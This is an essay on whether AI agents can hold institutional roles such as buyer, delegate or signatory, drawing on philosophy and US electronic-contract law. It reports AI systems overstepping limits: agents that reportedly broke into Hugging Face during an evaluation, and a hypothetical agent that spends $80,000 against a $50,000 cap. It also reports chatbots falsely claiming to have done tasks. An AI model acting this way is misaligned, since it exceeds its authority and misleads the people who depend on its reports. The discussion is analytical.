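# Should AI Agents Hold Institutional Roles That Carry Deontic Powers?

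## What is an institutional role, and what are deontic powers?

An institutional role is a position defined by an institution's rules, such as buyer, company director, judge or minister. It comes with rights, duties and powers that belong to the position more than to the person, so a new finance director can sign whatever the old one could from the first day. The American philosopher John Searle used the term "deontic powers", from the Greek word for duty, for these rights, duties, permissions and kinds of authority. Some of them affect other people or organisations, as when a judge ends a marriage or a buyer's signature puts a company in debt.

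The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* describes an institution, roughly, as a structure of roles that human persons occupy, each distinguished by its tasks and rules. On that description, the non-human parts of an institution are things like buildings and raw materials. That is a poor fit for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions, such as buying or negotiating, with little or no human review of each step. When an AI agent places an order, does it hold the role of buyer, or does it only exercise a power that belongs to the company using it?

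Three questions are easily confused here: whether an AI agent *can* hold such a role at all, given what roles are; whether present law lets it; and whether it *should*, which depends on who gains and who bears the losses. A yes to one does not settle the others, since a legislature could, for example, give a role to something unfit for it.

### Searle's formula

People can pay with a twenty-euro note only because they collectively accept it as money. A pocket knife, by contrast, cuts because of its shape and hardness, whatever anyone thinks of it. Searle uses both examples in *Human Social Reality and Language*. He calls the note's function a status function, meaning one that a thing can perform only because people recognise it as having a certain status. He writes the rule behind it as "X counts as Y in context C". Here X is the printed paper, Y is money, and C is, say, the euro area.

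The status changes what people may do and what they owe. Somebody with the note can pay off a debt, and the creditor then has no right to ask for the money again. This is an example of a deontic power, and in Searle's view the whole purpose of status functions is to create such powers.

The formula can be applied repeatedly, so that what counts as one thing can in turn count as another. In Searle's illustration, some noises count as an English sentence, some sentences count as a promise, some promises count as a contract, and some contracts count as getting married. An online purchase has similar layers: a click counts as submitting a form, the form counts as an order, and the order counts as an offer to buy.

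X can also be a person. The president of the United States has what Searle calls a positive power, to veto legislation, and a negative one, the obligation to give a State of the Union message. Searle later loosened the formula in two ways that matter for roles. First, people can create a status without a rule, as when colleagues make Sally the boss by putting off every decision until she arrives. Second, sometimes there is no X. People set up a corporation by declaring that it exists, without declaring any building or group to be the corporation, and it can then have officers and shareholders.

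Statuses usually rest on other statuses. *A Realer Institutional Reality* (Flynn, 2012) traces one such chain. Barack Obama could command the US Army because he was president. He was president because of an electoral vote and a swearing-in, which counted because of the Constitution. The Constitution counted because the states ratified it under a procedure that it lays down itself. On Searle's account, all that lies beneath this is people's acceptance, which need not be approval, since people go along with institutions they would happily abolish. A purchasing manager's authority likewise rests on a job appointment, which rests on the authority of the board, which rests on company law. So asking whether an AI agent holds a role partly means asking whether any chain of this kind leads to that agent.

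Searle argues that deontic powers work by giving people reasons to act that do not depend on what they want. Someone who has promised to give a talk has a reason to get out of bed even if he would rather stay in it. Searle lets X be a person or an object, and an object such as a banknote does not have to act on reasons. The holder of a role does, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine could.

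### Hohfeld's pairs

"Deontic power" is a loose term, since it covers duties as well as powers. Donohue (2020) objects to this in *Social Ontology and Social Normativity*. Suppose Belinda borrows Larry's drill and promises to return it by Friday. Searle would count Belinda's obligation as a negative power of hers, but it doesn't enable her to make anybody do anything. If anyone has power here, it is Larry. The objection looks sound, and it matters because the law treats a person who owes something very differently from a person who can decide what others owe.

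Lawyers have a more precise vocabulary for this, which comes from Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist of the early twentieth century. Hohfeld noticed that judges and scholars used the word "right" for several different things, and he sorted these into pairs. Each pair describes one relation between two people, from each person's side. *Hohfeld on Rights* reproduces his scheme, which uses "privilege" and "no-right" where many later writers use "liberty" and "no-claim".

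| One side has a | The other side has a | Example from a sale of parts |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Duty | The supplier has delivered and has a claim to the price. The buyer has a duty to pay. |
| Liberty | No-claim | The buyer may go elsewhere next time. The supplier has no claim that it stay. |
| Power | Liability | The supplier has made an offer. The buyer can turn it into a contract by accepting, and the supplier is open to that change. |
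| Immunity | Disability | A stranger cannot sell the supplier's stock. The supplier is immune to any attempt. |

Donohue describes the scheme as having two levels. The first consists of claims, duties and liberties, which concern what people must or may do. The second consists of powers and immunities, which concern who can change what people must or may do, and who is protected from such changes. A legal power is the ability to change someone's legal position by an act.

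Hohfeld's example of a power is an offer sent by post. A writes to B, offering to sell B a piece of land for $10,000. Before the letter arrives, B can do nothing about A's land. Afterwards, B can create a contract by posting an acceptance, and from that moment A must sell and B must pay. While the offer is open, A has a liability in Hohfeld's sense, meaning that B can change A's legal position, though A owes nothing yet. The offer stays open until a reasonable time has passed or A withdraws it. If the land would sell for $15,000, Hohfeld valued B's position at about $5,000.

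### Power, permission and plain ability

In everyday speech, "she can't do that" may mean that a rule forbids the act or that the act would not work. The two are distinct for institutional acts, which can be forbidden and still take effect. The logicians Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot gave an influential formal account of this difference, under the name of institutionalised power. *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, by Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich, summarises the account by saying that a power exists where, within some institution, certain behaviour by certain parties *counts as* a way of bringing about a new state of rights and duties. In a university department, for example, a secretary's signature may count as the employer's. This definition applies Searle's "counts as" to acts, and it does not require the person acting to have permission.

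Sileno and colleagues point out that under canon law, an ordained priest who leaves the priesthood keeps his sacramental powers. The Church does not allow him to use them, but if he does, the act takes effect. Hohfeld gives a commercial example in which a landowner promises Y never to sell to Z, then sells to Z anyway. The sale breaches the landowner's duty to Y, but it still transfers the land.

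A person can also have permission without institutional power. Where smoking is allowed, smokers have permission but no institutional power, because lighting a cigarette changes nobody's rights. In Donohue's example, Patty employs Matty. If Patty had given Matty orders before Matty signed the employment contract, Patty would have broken no rule, but the orders would have had no effect.

People who write rules for software agents have distinguished between power and permission for years. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (2010) describes a protocol in which a chair gives participants access to a shared resource, called "the floor". A participant who requests the floor without the power to do so gets no answer, but also no penalty. If the chair assigns the floor without the power to do so, nothing changes, but a chair who assigns it when prohibited from doing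 so faces a sanction. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language eFLINT* (2025), which discusses a programming language for writing norms, uses the example of a purchase. Signing the agreement creates an obligation to pay, and someone who lacks permission to sign may still have the power to do so.

Most computer systems don't distinguish between having permission to do something and having the power to do it. Sileno and colleagues give the access rules of databases and web servers as examples. Treating the two as the same works when the only question is who may read a file, but it works less well when the software is spending money.

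*Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026), written with AI agents in mind, distinguishes a further element, ability, which is what an agent can in fact bring about. In its example, an owner leaves goods with a broker, who has a contractual power to sell them. Under the model's simplified rules, the broker loses that power on going bankrupt, but still has the ability to hand over the goods in the shop to a customer who pays cash. A broker who has sold everything still has the power to sell, but has no goods left to sell. For an AI agent, a working login and a stored payment card are abilities. They do not show that the agent had permission to place a given order, or that the order binds anybody.

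### Whose power is it?

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to have rights and duties in its own name. Human beings are legal persons, and so are companies and most universities. Legal capacity is the narrower ability of a legal person to do a given kind of legal act for itself. A small child, for example, can inherit a fortune but generally lacks the capacity to make a binding contract to spend it.

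In agency law, an agent acts on behalf of a person or company, called the principal, in dealings with a third party, such as a supplier. Calling a system an "AI agent" does not make it an agent in this sense. Whether it could be one depends on legal tests that mostly concern the principal. In *Leisure Investments (Gibraltar) Limited v. Film Exhibitors Limited* (1993), for example, the Gibraltar Court of Appeal held that an agent's own statement is not enough to create the appearance of authority.

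A company can make a contract only through someone who acts for it. Under the University of York's *Ordinance 12*, a contract binds the university if the person signing for it has the necessary capacity and the university's authority, which may come from an express rule or follow from the person's post. The university *holds* the power to contract, and the person signing *exercises* it. Attribution is the legal term for the step that connects the two, in which the law treats an act by one person, or by a machine, as the act of somebody else.

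On Hohfeld's analysis, however, appointing an agent gives the agent a legal power too. The agent can change the principal's legal position, and the principal has a matching liability. So an employee with authority to buy holds a power, even though the debts and the goods go to the employer. A pen holds no such power, and neither does a vending machine, although it concludes sales all day. An AI agent that buys parts could resemble the employee or the vending machine, and whether it holds a power depends on which comparison is better.

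### Contracting party, delegate, signatory

The contracting party holds the rights and duties that the contract creates. It can make an offer, accept one, agree to changes, release the other side from a promise, and sue if the other side does not perform. It must also perform its own side of the contract and pay damages if it fails. Only a legal person can be a contracting party, because nothing else can owe the money or own the goods.

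A delegate acts for a principal within limits. The delegate has the power to bind the principal and owes duties mostly to the principal: to follow instructions, stay within the limits and account for what was spent. Organisations tend to express the limits as sums of money. The University of Bath's *Policy on authority limits* (2024) leaves most limits to heads of department, but requires the director of finance to approve any purchase above £10,000. A head of department who skips that step has broken the policy. The policy alone doesn't determine whether the university must still pay the seller, because the seller never agreed to it.

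The signatory is the person whose signature completes a document. Institutions often keep this role separate from the delegate's. *Power to enter into Contracts* (2024), a set of rules from City St George's, a London university, requires that a transaction be approved first and then specifies who may sign. A transfer of freehold land worth more than £5 million needs two signatories, one from a pool of council members and one from a pool of executives; below that sum, two executives can sign. The signatories need not have negotiated the deal, and they do not become the buyer or seller. A signatory has the power to make an approved draft binding and a duty not to sign without the approval.

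One person can fill all three roles, as a self-employed plumber does when buying a van. In a large firm, three different people may fill them, or the company and two of its staff may.

### The $80,000 order

AI agents now do some of the work that goes with these roles, especially the delegate's. Firms and consumers let them compare suppliers, negotiate prices, place orders and pay. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation went outside their remit and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Marino and colleagues cite the episode as a warning that agents authorized to use tools for a task may combine the effects of those tools to gain access that the designers never intended.

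A similar case can arise in business without a break-in. Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to buy parts and instructs it to spend no more than $50,000. The agent has a login to a supplier's ordering site, and nobody at the company reviews its orders before they go out. The agent orders $80,000 worth of parts, and the supplier confirms the order.

The agent had no permission to place an order of that size, but it had the ability, because the login still worked above $50,000. We cannot tell from the instruction alone whether the order also exercised a power, either the company's or the agent's. If it did, the supplier has a claim to the full $80,000 and the company has a duty to pay it, whatever the company now thinks of its software. If it did not, the company owes nothing under the contract, even though the supplier has already packed $80,000 worth of parts.

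## Can something that is not a moral agent hold a role?

A moral agent is someone who can tell right from wrong, act on that judgment, and fairly be blamed for failing to. Most adults qualify, while newborn babies and thermostats do not. If only moral agents can hold institutional roles, then the software that ordered $80,000 worth of parts probably never held the role of buyer, and any power it exercised was the manufacturer's. If other things can hold roles too, an AI agent might have powers of its own, whether or not current law grants it any.

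### Is recognition enough?

Searle's account of money and other statuses suggests an argument in favour of AI agents:

1. Something has an institutional status if people collectively recognise it as having that status.
2. People can recognise either a person or an object in this way.
3. An institutional role is a status.
4. People can collectively recognise an AI agent as the holder of a role.
5. Therefore an AI agent can hold a role.

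In *Social Ontology*, Searle (2006) counts money, property and marriage among the things that could not exist without conscious agents to recognise them. These agents need language and collective intentionality, which is Searle's term for the capacity to believe, want and intend things together. A violinist, for example, plays her part as a contribution to the orchestra's performance of a symphony. If a buyer's AI agent and a supplier's AI agent treat each other as trading partners, but no human accepts the arrangement, then on Searle's view they have created no roles unless the programs are conscious.

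The thing that receives the status has to meet far fewer requirements, since even a piece of paper can receive one. *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* (Miller, 2005) explains that, for Searle, something has a status function if it has deontic powers *or if the people who use it have them*. A police officer has the right to stop and search people, whereas a five-dollar note has no rights but its holder can exchange it for goods. So even if everybody recognises an AI agent as "our buyer", its status may be like the banknote's, with all the powers belonging to the company that uses it. The argument works only if the AI agent is more like the officer.

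Searle's later work suggests that something that is not a moral agent cannot hold a role. Guli' and Moretti (2025) explain in *Critique of telic power* that Searle treats social roles as a special kind of status, whose holders exercise their own agency or are subject to other people's. Deontic powers work because people recognise a status, their own or somebody else's. A lecturer holds office hours because she recognises that she is a lecturer. Searle also defines power over others as the ability to intentionally get them to do what one wants. By that definition, an AI agent without intentions would not have power over others. A defender of the recognition view could drop the requirement of intention, but would then need another explanation of why a judge holds powers and a gavel does not.

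Recognition is also a poor source of moral rights and duties. *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World* objects that people have human rights even where nobody recognises them, and Miller made much the same point in 2005. If refusing recognition cannot take away a moral right, it is hard to see how granting it could impose a moral duty on something otherwise incapable of having one. This objection does not apply to purely institutional powers, such as the power to accept an offer on a company's behalf, because they exist through rules that people accept and could change.

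Sometimes people openly refuse. *The AI agent that bit back*, from the German internet research institute HIIG, describes an AI agent called MJ Rathbun that submitted code to a software library with about 130 million downloads a month. The reviewer rejected the code because the library requires every contribution to have a human contact who can take responsibility for it. Other cases are harder to interpret. The supplier's website accepted the $80,000 order, but this shows only that the supplier accepted the manufacturer as a customer. The supplier may not have known that an AI agent was involved.

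### Miller's case against

Twenty years after his criticism of Searle, Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, argued that robots cannot hold institutional roles in the proper sense. In outline:

1. Institutional roles consist partly of institutional rights and duties.
2. Many of these rights and duties, and perhaps all of them, are also moral ones.
3. Only a moral agent can have moral duties.
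4. Robots are not moral agents.
5. Therefore robots cannot hold roles that include such duties, and can only perform tasks in institutional settings.

Miller defines an institution as a joint enterprise that serves a collective good, such as security or housing. A police officer's right to arrest people comes partly from the community's need for security. Moral principles, such as the one against killing the innocent, limit that right. He uses "organisation" for any structure of people acting together, whether their purpose is good, bad or neither. He accepts that robots could hold simple *organisational* roles. Two robots could spend their days lifting pianos onto trucks, each adjusting to the other's movements. But they would not have chosen to move pianos, and they would have no obligations to anyone.

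The more institutional duties are also moral duties, the more roles this argument rules out. Miller says that institutional duties are "frequently, if not invariably" moral ones. If they are only frequently moral, some roles remain open, and he grants that robots might occupy roles adjusted to have no moral element. Buying parts is a borderline case. An employee who reorders the same valves whenever stock runs low has few moral decisions to make, but still has duties not to take bribes, mislead suppliers or waste the company's money. A firm that gives the work to an AI agent can assign those duties to a human manager, which leaves the agent a smaller role than the employee had.

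Miller restricts his claim to existing robots and those of the near future, because nobody has evidence about later ones. Some of his supporting claims are now out of date. He wrote that robots lack general intelligence and can do only specialised tasks, under precise rules, in narrow domains. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested language models that could book rooms, place orders, deploy software and post announcements, all in the same office chat and in response to requests in ordinary English.

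Miller also expected a robot to need a non-moral substitute for every moral rule. Instead of a rule against killing innocent people, it might have a rule against firing at anyone without a weapon or uniform, which would fail against spies. That worry is weaker now because language models work with words like "innocent" directly, having learned from many human judgements how to apply them. Nobody has to reduce the concept to a checklist first, though the models can still get a case wrong.

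Other parts of Miller's argument do not obviously depend on capability. He says that robots are not conscious and do not care about anything and, following Kant, that they can comply with a moral rule but not for the rule's own sake. An AI agent might treat every supplier honestly, give good reasons for doing so and pass any test of moral judgement. Someone who agreed with Miller could still say that it didn't care. Better performance will not settle this disagreement, because the disagreement is about what moral agency is.

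Miller also claims that robots cannot choose their ultimate ends. This is largely a matter of design, since humans give robots their ends and few developers want an AI agent that picks its own. Choosing ultimate ends also seems too much to ask of most role-holders. In Miller's example, President Truman and many others had to work out what winning the Second World War would consist of, but a purchasing clerk has no such say in what the factory is for. Clerks do have to interpret vague goals, such as getting "enough valves for the spring", but AI agents can do that too.

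Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a test of accountability that does not depend on detecting feelings. He argues that an AI system can be accountable if it is strongly enough committed to the relevant norms, and that its behaviour can reveal whether it is. The sign of commitment is what he calls meta-reflection, a system's capacity to change its way of thinking when its internal limits change, so that it keeps serving the goal as well as those limits allow. Obedience is neither necessary nor sufficient. Someone who breaks a norm while committed to it is open to blame, whereas a system that breaks one without that commitment is merely incompetent.

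Engineers might apply this to the parts order by giving the agent less working memory or less time and seeing whether it reorganised its work to stay within $50,000. They could carry out this test, which is an advantage over asking whether the agent cares. But persisting in a goal is not the same as owing something to somebody. A burglar with less time may adapt his plan, but he doesn't owe the burglary to anyone. Similarly, an agent that kept to the spending limit under every condition might not owe it to the manufacturer to do so.

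### Promising, and answering for a promise

A promise creates a duty to a particular person. In Löhr's example in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, someone who promises to mow your lawn and doesn't do it has let you down, and you can complain on your own behalf in a way that strangers cannot. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert explains such duties by joint commitment. On her account, two people make a promise by jointly committing themselves, through an explicit process, to the decision that one of them will do a certain thing.

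Raimo Tuomela, a Finnish philosopher, similarly based institutions on what the members of a group collectively accept. Garcia-Godinez, in *What Are Institutional Groups?*, who draws on Tuomela, describes an institutional group as a structure of roles that its members fill together. Rights and duties connect the roles, so a dean can require a report from a lecturer, and the lecturer then has to write it. These accounts suggest an argument against AI agents:

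1. Holding a role involves having commitments to particular others.
2. To have such commitments, something must be able to make them, answer for them and respond when the other side demands performance.
3. AI agents cannot do all of this.
4. Therefore AI agents cannot hold roles.

Some philosophers think that AI agents cannot hold roles because they cannot make promises. In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), Justin Tiehen argues that large language models cannot learn or understand causal relations. He concludes that they cannot understand other minds, since that requires understanding what causes people to act, and that they therefore cannot make statements or promises. Tiehen takes the claim about causation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. That claim is less convincing for AI agents than for a program that only reads text, because an agent that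 changes a line of code, watches the program fail and then fixes the line is learning from the effects of its own actions.

People are bound even by promises they don't intend to keep, which counts against an objection others would raise, that software cannot promise because it lacks intentions. *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* (Liberman, 2020) explains that promising expresses a resolve to do something, and that anyone who publicly expresses a resolve takes on the commitments that go with it, whether or not the resolve is real. So the lack of a resolve on a given occasion does not prevent a promise. This does not show that an AI agent can promise, because an insincere person could have resolved to do the thing, and it is unclear whether an AI agent ever could.

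Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, contrasts two accounts of why people should keep promises. On the first account, promising is a social practice, and a promise-breaker breaks its rules. People could then perhaps change the rules to admit AI agents. On the second, breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. A supplier is just as disappointed when a customer's AI agent cancels an order as when a human customer does, but somebody must still have wronged the supplier.

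Engineers sometimes use the word "promise" much more loosely. In Promise Theory, which describes cooperation between people or machines, anything with eyes "effectively promises to be able to see" (*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This usage may help in tracing which part of a system relied on which. But a promise in this sense creates no debt, so a supplier can't use it to establish who owes the money.

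A promise in the ordinary sense also presupposes that the speaker can do what is promised. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, gave chatbots 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". In one setup the chatbots had no tools, ran only when the user wrote to them and had not been told about either limitation. Four small open-weight models promised something they could not do, or falsely reported having done it, in 45.9% of their responses. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, did so in 4.4%. Telling the small models about their limitations nearly halved their failures. An AI agent's ability to keep its word therefore depends partly on the tools and information its deployer provides, much as an employee's does.

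Answering for a promise is harder. Many philosophers hold a proxy view, on which the real speaker is the person or company behind the chatbot when it seems to promise something. Löhr quotes Philip Nickel, who calls it "absurd" to hold a computer system accountable for its promises. In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens asks whether a person who receives a promise by email has really received one, now that a language model may have written it. On the proxy view, the person has, provided that somebody is answerable for the email.

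Löhr thinks this fails for advanced assistants that keep learning from their users. His example is an imaginary "Alexa 2.0" that promises to buy a new product as soon as it comes out, and then doesn't. Amazon can check that the program works, but the company didn't make the promise and can't give the assistant's reasons for breaking it. Löhr concludes that people must either broaden their idea of responsibility to include such machines, which he prefers, or accept that the machines are not really speaking.

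Löhr concedes, though, that if a user buys chocolate through Alexa, the contract is with Amazon, and that if socks arrive instead, Amazon owes the apology. This concession matters for commercial roles. The parts order is the same kind of purchase, so even a critic of the proxy view would probably say that the manufacturer, if anyone, made the promise to pay.

The remaining ability is responding to demands. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz doubt that chatbots can apologise, because apologising means expressing remorse and taking responsibility, whereas a chatbot produces the words because people say such things. An agent can often resolve a supplier's complaint without remorse by correcting the order, but to do so it has to know whose demands count.

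Wei and colleagues tested this directly in a simulated office chat. An AI agent had promised a colleague to do something once a condition was met, such as booking a room once the agenda was final. The researchers wrote the promise into the chat themselves so that every model started with the same one. Somebody then called the task off. Only the colleague who had received the promise could release the agent from it, unless that colleague or the operator's policy had authorised someone else.

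Wei and colleagues found that, without a written policy, the small model Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promise in 69% of runs after the colleague had cancelled it. It typically acknowledged the cancellation and then booked the room. The stronger gpt-6.1-sol never did this, but it dropped the promise in 83% of runs in which a different colleague, who had no authority to cancel it, told it to. Adding one paragraph of policy about who could cancel what almost eliminated that error and raised the share of cases gpt-6.1-sol handled fully correctly from 50% to 81%.

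*The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (2026) argues that language models reproduce the language of roles without any lasting commitment to a role. The small model's behaviour fits that description, but the experiment also suggests a remedy. When the agents kept a written record of their commitments, four of the five models tested stopped carrying out promises that the right person had released them from. AI agents can therefore learn to respond properly to a demand, or developers can build that ability in. These results do not affect the claim that AI agents cannot *owe* a response, and the case against letting them hold roles now depends mainly on that claim.

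### The comparison with companies

A company has no feelings and is not conscious, yet it buys parts, owes money and takes the blame for oil spills. Christian List and Philip Pettit are among the philosophers who treat organised groups as agents in their own right, with beliefs, desires and intentions. List extended the comparison to AI in *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (2021). The argument is roughly this:

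1. Some companies can bear responsibility of their own, beyond that of their members.
2. They can do so because of how they are organised, without being human or conscious.
3. Developers could organise an AI system in the same relevant way.
4. Therefore an AI system could bear responsibility, and with it the duties of a role.

List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, defends the claim about companies partly by pointing to collective harms that individual responsibility doesn't fully cover. List is more tentative about AI, suggesting that AI systems might qualify as responsible moral agents under certain conditions. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers have engineered them to function as moral agents, or some arrangement transfers the liability, or both.

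The usual reply is that companies act through their human members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kirk Ludwig holds that what the US Supreme Court does at any time is just what its justices do at that time. Miller also analyses joint action as the actions of individuals who share an end. If they are right, a company's understanding of right and wrong comes from its members, and an AI agent has no human members who could provide it.

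Companies that use AI agents are now mixed groups of humans and AI. Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* argues that if AI systems replaced some members of a company such as Boeing, the remaining humans could still supply moral understanding. However, a group is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply that understanding to the action, which requires humans to play a suitable part in bringing the action about. Nobody at the manufacturer looked at the $80,000 order, so on this account the manufacturer may not be morally culpable for it, though the managers who decided to do without a review might be. The manufacturer could still owe the money, since people and companies routinely owe money without having done anything wrong.

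The comparison with companies shows that the holder of a role need not itself be conscious. It gives much weaker support to the claim that a role can do without conscious beings altogether, because companies have always had some. A fine hurts a company's owners and worries its managers, who then change what the company does. It is unclear whether anything similar could happen to an AI system. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), whom Löhr quotes, point out that two of the chatbots they discuss have no interests, so losing credibility is not bad for them. Developers can train a system to avoid penalties, but they are then adjusting the system, which they could do without the penalty.

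### Powers without duties

An AI agent might still have powers even if it can have no duties. This intermediate view builds on Hohfeld's separation of powers from duties:

1. Having a power to change someone's legal position does not in itself involve owing anything.
2. An institution can create such a power by making a certain kind of act count, whoever or whatever performs it.
3. Therefore an institution could give an AI agent a power and leave all the duties with a person or company.

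Suppose the manufacturer tells its suppliers that it will honour any order from its AI agent up to $50,000. The agent orders $30,000 worth of parts. The manufacturer must now pay and the supplier must deliver, while the agent owes neither of them anything. Nobody needs to know whether the agent has intentions or cares about suppliers. Hohfeld's definition makes it difficult to say that the agent holds the power, since he tied powers to facts that human beings control by their will. The manufacturer chose to deploy the agent and can switch it off, so a strict follower of Hohfeld would say the power belongs to the manufacturer.

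But the AI agent chooses the supplier, quantity and price, and the manufacturer learns of them afterwards, whereas a vending machine's owner sets the terms in advance. If a power belongs to whatever decides the terms of the deal, the AI agent has a power that the vending machine lacks. Both descriptions are defensible, and the manufacturer owes the $30,000 under either.

The missing duties matter when the agent orders $80,000 worth. A human buyer who did that would have breached a duty to the manufacturer, which could demand an explanation, dismiss the buyer or perhaps recover some of the loss. The agent has breached no duty, and the manufacturer can only repair, restrict or replace it. Miller describes this as the difference between authority, which works on someone who can answer for what they do, and causal control.

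A company that gives an AI agent powers without duties therefore has to limit the agent by other means. It can limit the agent's power, by telling suppliers which orders are valid, or its ability to spend, by using a payment card that stops working at $50,000. Marino and colleagues warn of "lingering powers", which remain in place when they should have ended. If the manufacturer retires its agent but forgets to tell the suppliers, an old copy of the software might still be able to place orders that the suppliers have good reason to honour. A former employee who could still place orders would at least have a duty not to.

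This view gives the AI agent less than a full role, which normally combines powers with duties. How much less depends on the role:

| View | Contracting party | Delegate | Signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Possible, if people accept the AI agent as something that can owe and own | Possible, if the principal and third parties accept it as more than a tool | Possible, if the institution accepts its signature as its own |
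| Miller | No, if the duties to pay and deal honestly are partly moral | Only in a reduced role without moral duties | Only where signing calls for no moral judgement |
| Commitment | Not unless it can answer for its promises; until then the company is the party | It can pass on the company's promises, but owes the company no loyalty | It can complete the document, but cannot vouch for it |
| Comparison with companies | Possible in principle for a suitably organised AI system; critics would require human members | Possible on the same condition | Possible on the same condition |
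| Powers without duties | No, because accepting an offer creates duties | Yes, for the power to bind the principal | Yes, for the power to make an approved draft binding |

The role of contracting party is the hardest to split, because using the power to accept an offer creates a duty to pay. An AI agent could accept the offer only if someone else took on the debt, and whoever did so would be the buyer.

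A signatory's power and duty are easier to separate, though separating them is not always wise. An AI agent can check that the right committee has approved a draft and then apply the signature that makes it binding. But institutions that ask for a second signature on a large sale of land usually want both a second check of the file and another person who would have to explain the signature if the sale went wrong.

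## Is a contract valid when no human reviewed it?

A contract normally requires an offer, an acceptance and an intention on both sides to be legally bound. When the manufacturer's AI agent ordered $80,000 worth of parts, nobody at the company knew about the order. The supplier's website may have confirmed it automatically, in which case nobody at the supplier knew either. The manufacturer could object that there is no contract because no human intended one. It could also object that the offer came from software and not from the company.

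Courts in many countries judge intention mainly by how people behave rather than by what they privately think, which weakens the objection about intention. Someone who signs a contract without reading it is generally still bound by it. But that person at least knows she is signing something, whereas the manufacturer's staff only set up the agent and let it run.

Legislatures have dealt with the two objections separately. Under rules on validity, a contract is not defective merely because no human was involved. Rules on attribution determine whose act the order was. Both are necessary because an offer can't create an obligation unless it is attributed to someone.

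### Electronic agents in US law

The main American text is the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA. The Commission consists of lawyers, judges and law professors whom the states appoint to draft statutes that each state can adopt. Every state except New York has adopted UETA, as the law firm Proskauer notes in *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act applies only if the parties have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from circumstances such as the manufacturer's account on the supplier's ordering site.

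UETA defines an electronic agent as a computer program, or other automated means, that independently starts an action or responds to electronic records without review by an individual. The definition does not depend on how sophisticated the program is. In the Commission's example, a carmaker's computer sends an order to a supplier's computer, which confirms it because the order falls within limits the supplier programmed in advance. An AI agent that compares suppliers and negotiates prices also fits the definition if nobody reviews its orders.

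Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", and an electronic agent can also form one with a human. According to the Commission's official comment, the intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. The carmaker's general decision to buy parts through software therefore takes the place of a decision to buy these particular parts. This is easy to accept when the carmaker fixed the conditions for an order beforehand, but harder to accept when an AI agent picked the supplier, quantity and price itself.

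The Commission foresaw this difficulty in 1999. Its comment quotes a 1996 law review article by Allen and Widdison on computers that might learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and it leaves courts free to interpret the definition in light of such developments. A broad reading would bring more systems within the Act but would not make any of them a party to a contract. The Act defines a person as an individual, company, government body or other legal or commercial entity, and the comment describes an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own.

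Section 9 deals with attribution. An electronic record is attributable to a person if it was the act of that person. This looks circular, since the difficulty is to know when a machine's output counts as a person's act. The official comment supplies the answer, which is that a person's acts include those of the person's human agents and electronic agents. It gives three examples of a purchase order by email or computer:

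- The buyer types her own name on it.
- An employee with authority types the buyer's name on it.
- The buyer's computer, which she has programmed to reorder when stock runs low, issues it with her name on it.

All three orders are the manufacturer's. The Commission adds that the rule may seem obvious but prevents anyone from ascribing the record to the machine. Under Section 9, the record's effect depends on the context, the parties' agreement and other law. So the section can attribute the $80,000 order to the manufacturer without establishing that the manufacturer has to pay $80,000.

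*Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024), by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, applies the same reasoning to chatbots. It treats a chatbot as a means by which a company makes contracts, much like a parking meter. The chatbot's ability to bind the company depends on whether customers reasonably understand that the company has authorised it to do so. A link on the company's website inviting customers to discuss their orders with its "smart assistant" might be enough.

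Under section 101(h) of the E-SIGN Act, a federal statute of 2000, nobody may deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Suppose a thief obtains the manufacturer's password and sets up an agent that orders parts in its name. The use of software does not invalidate the order, but the manufacturer can argue that the agent's action is attributable to the thief. Section 101(h) contains no test of attribution, so a court has to find one elsewhere, for example in state law. The Act lets a state replace these rules by adopting the official text of UETA, so they matter most in New York, which has not adopted it.

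### Mistakes by people and mistakes by machines

A buyer who wants 100 widgets might type 1,000 into a seller's website and submit the order before noticing. Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo an order like this if the seller's electronic agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. She must promptly tell the seller about the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning or destroying whatever arrived, and not have benefited from it. Sellers can avoid the problem by showing a confirmation screen, but they cannot exclude the rule by contract.

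A company whose own software makes the error has no such right. The Commission calls this a system error and leaves it to the ordinary law of mistake, with one exception. If the parties agreed to use a security procedure that would have detected the error, and only one of them used it, the party that did can avoid the effect of the faulty record.

The law of mistake is unlikely to help the manufacturer. In the United States, a party can generally get out of a contract because of its own mistake only if it did not bear the risk of that mistake, and either the other side had reason to know of the mistake or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The manufacturer gave its agent a login that worked above $50,000, which suggests that it bore the risk. It also may not have made a mistake in the legal sense. American law distinguishes false beliefs about existing facts from wrong predictions,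 and trusting the agent to stay within the limit looks more like a prediction.

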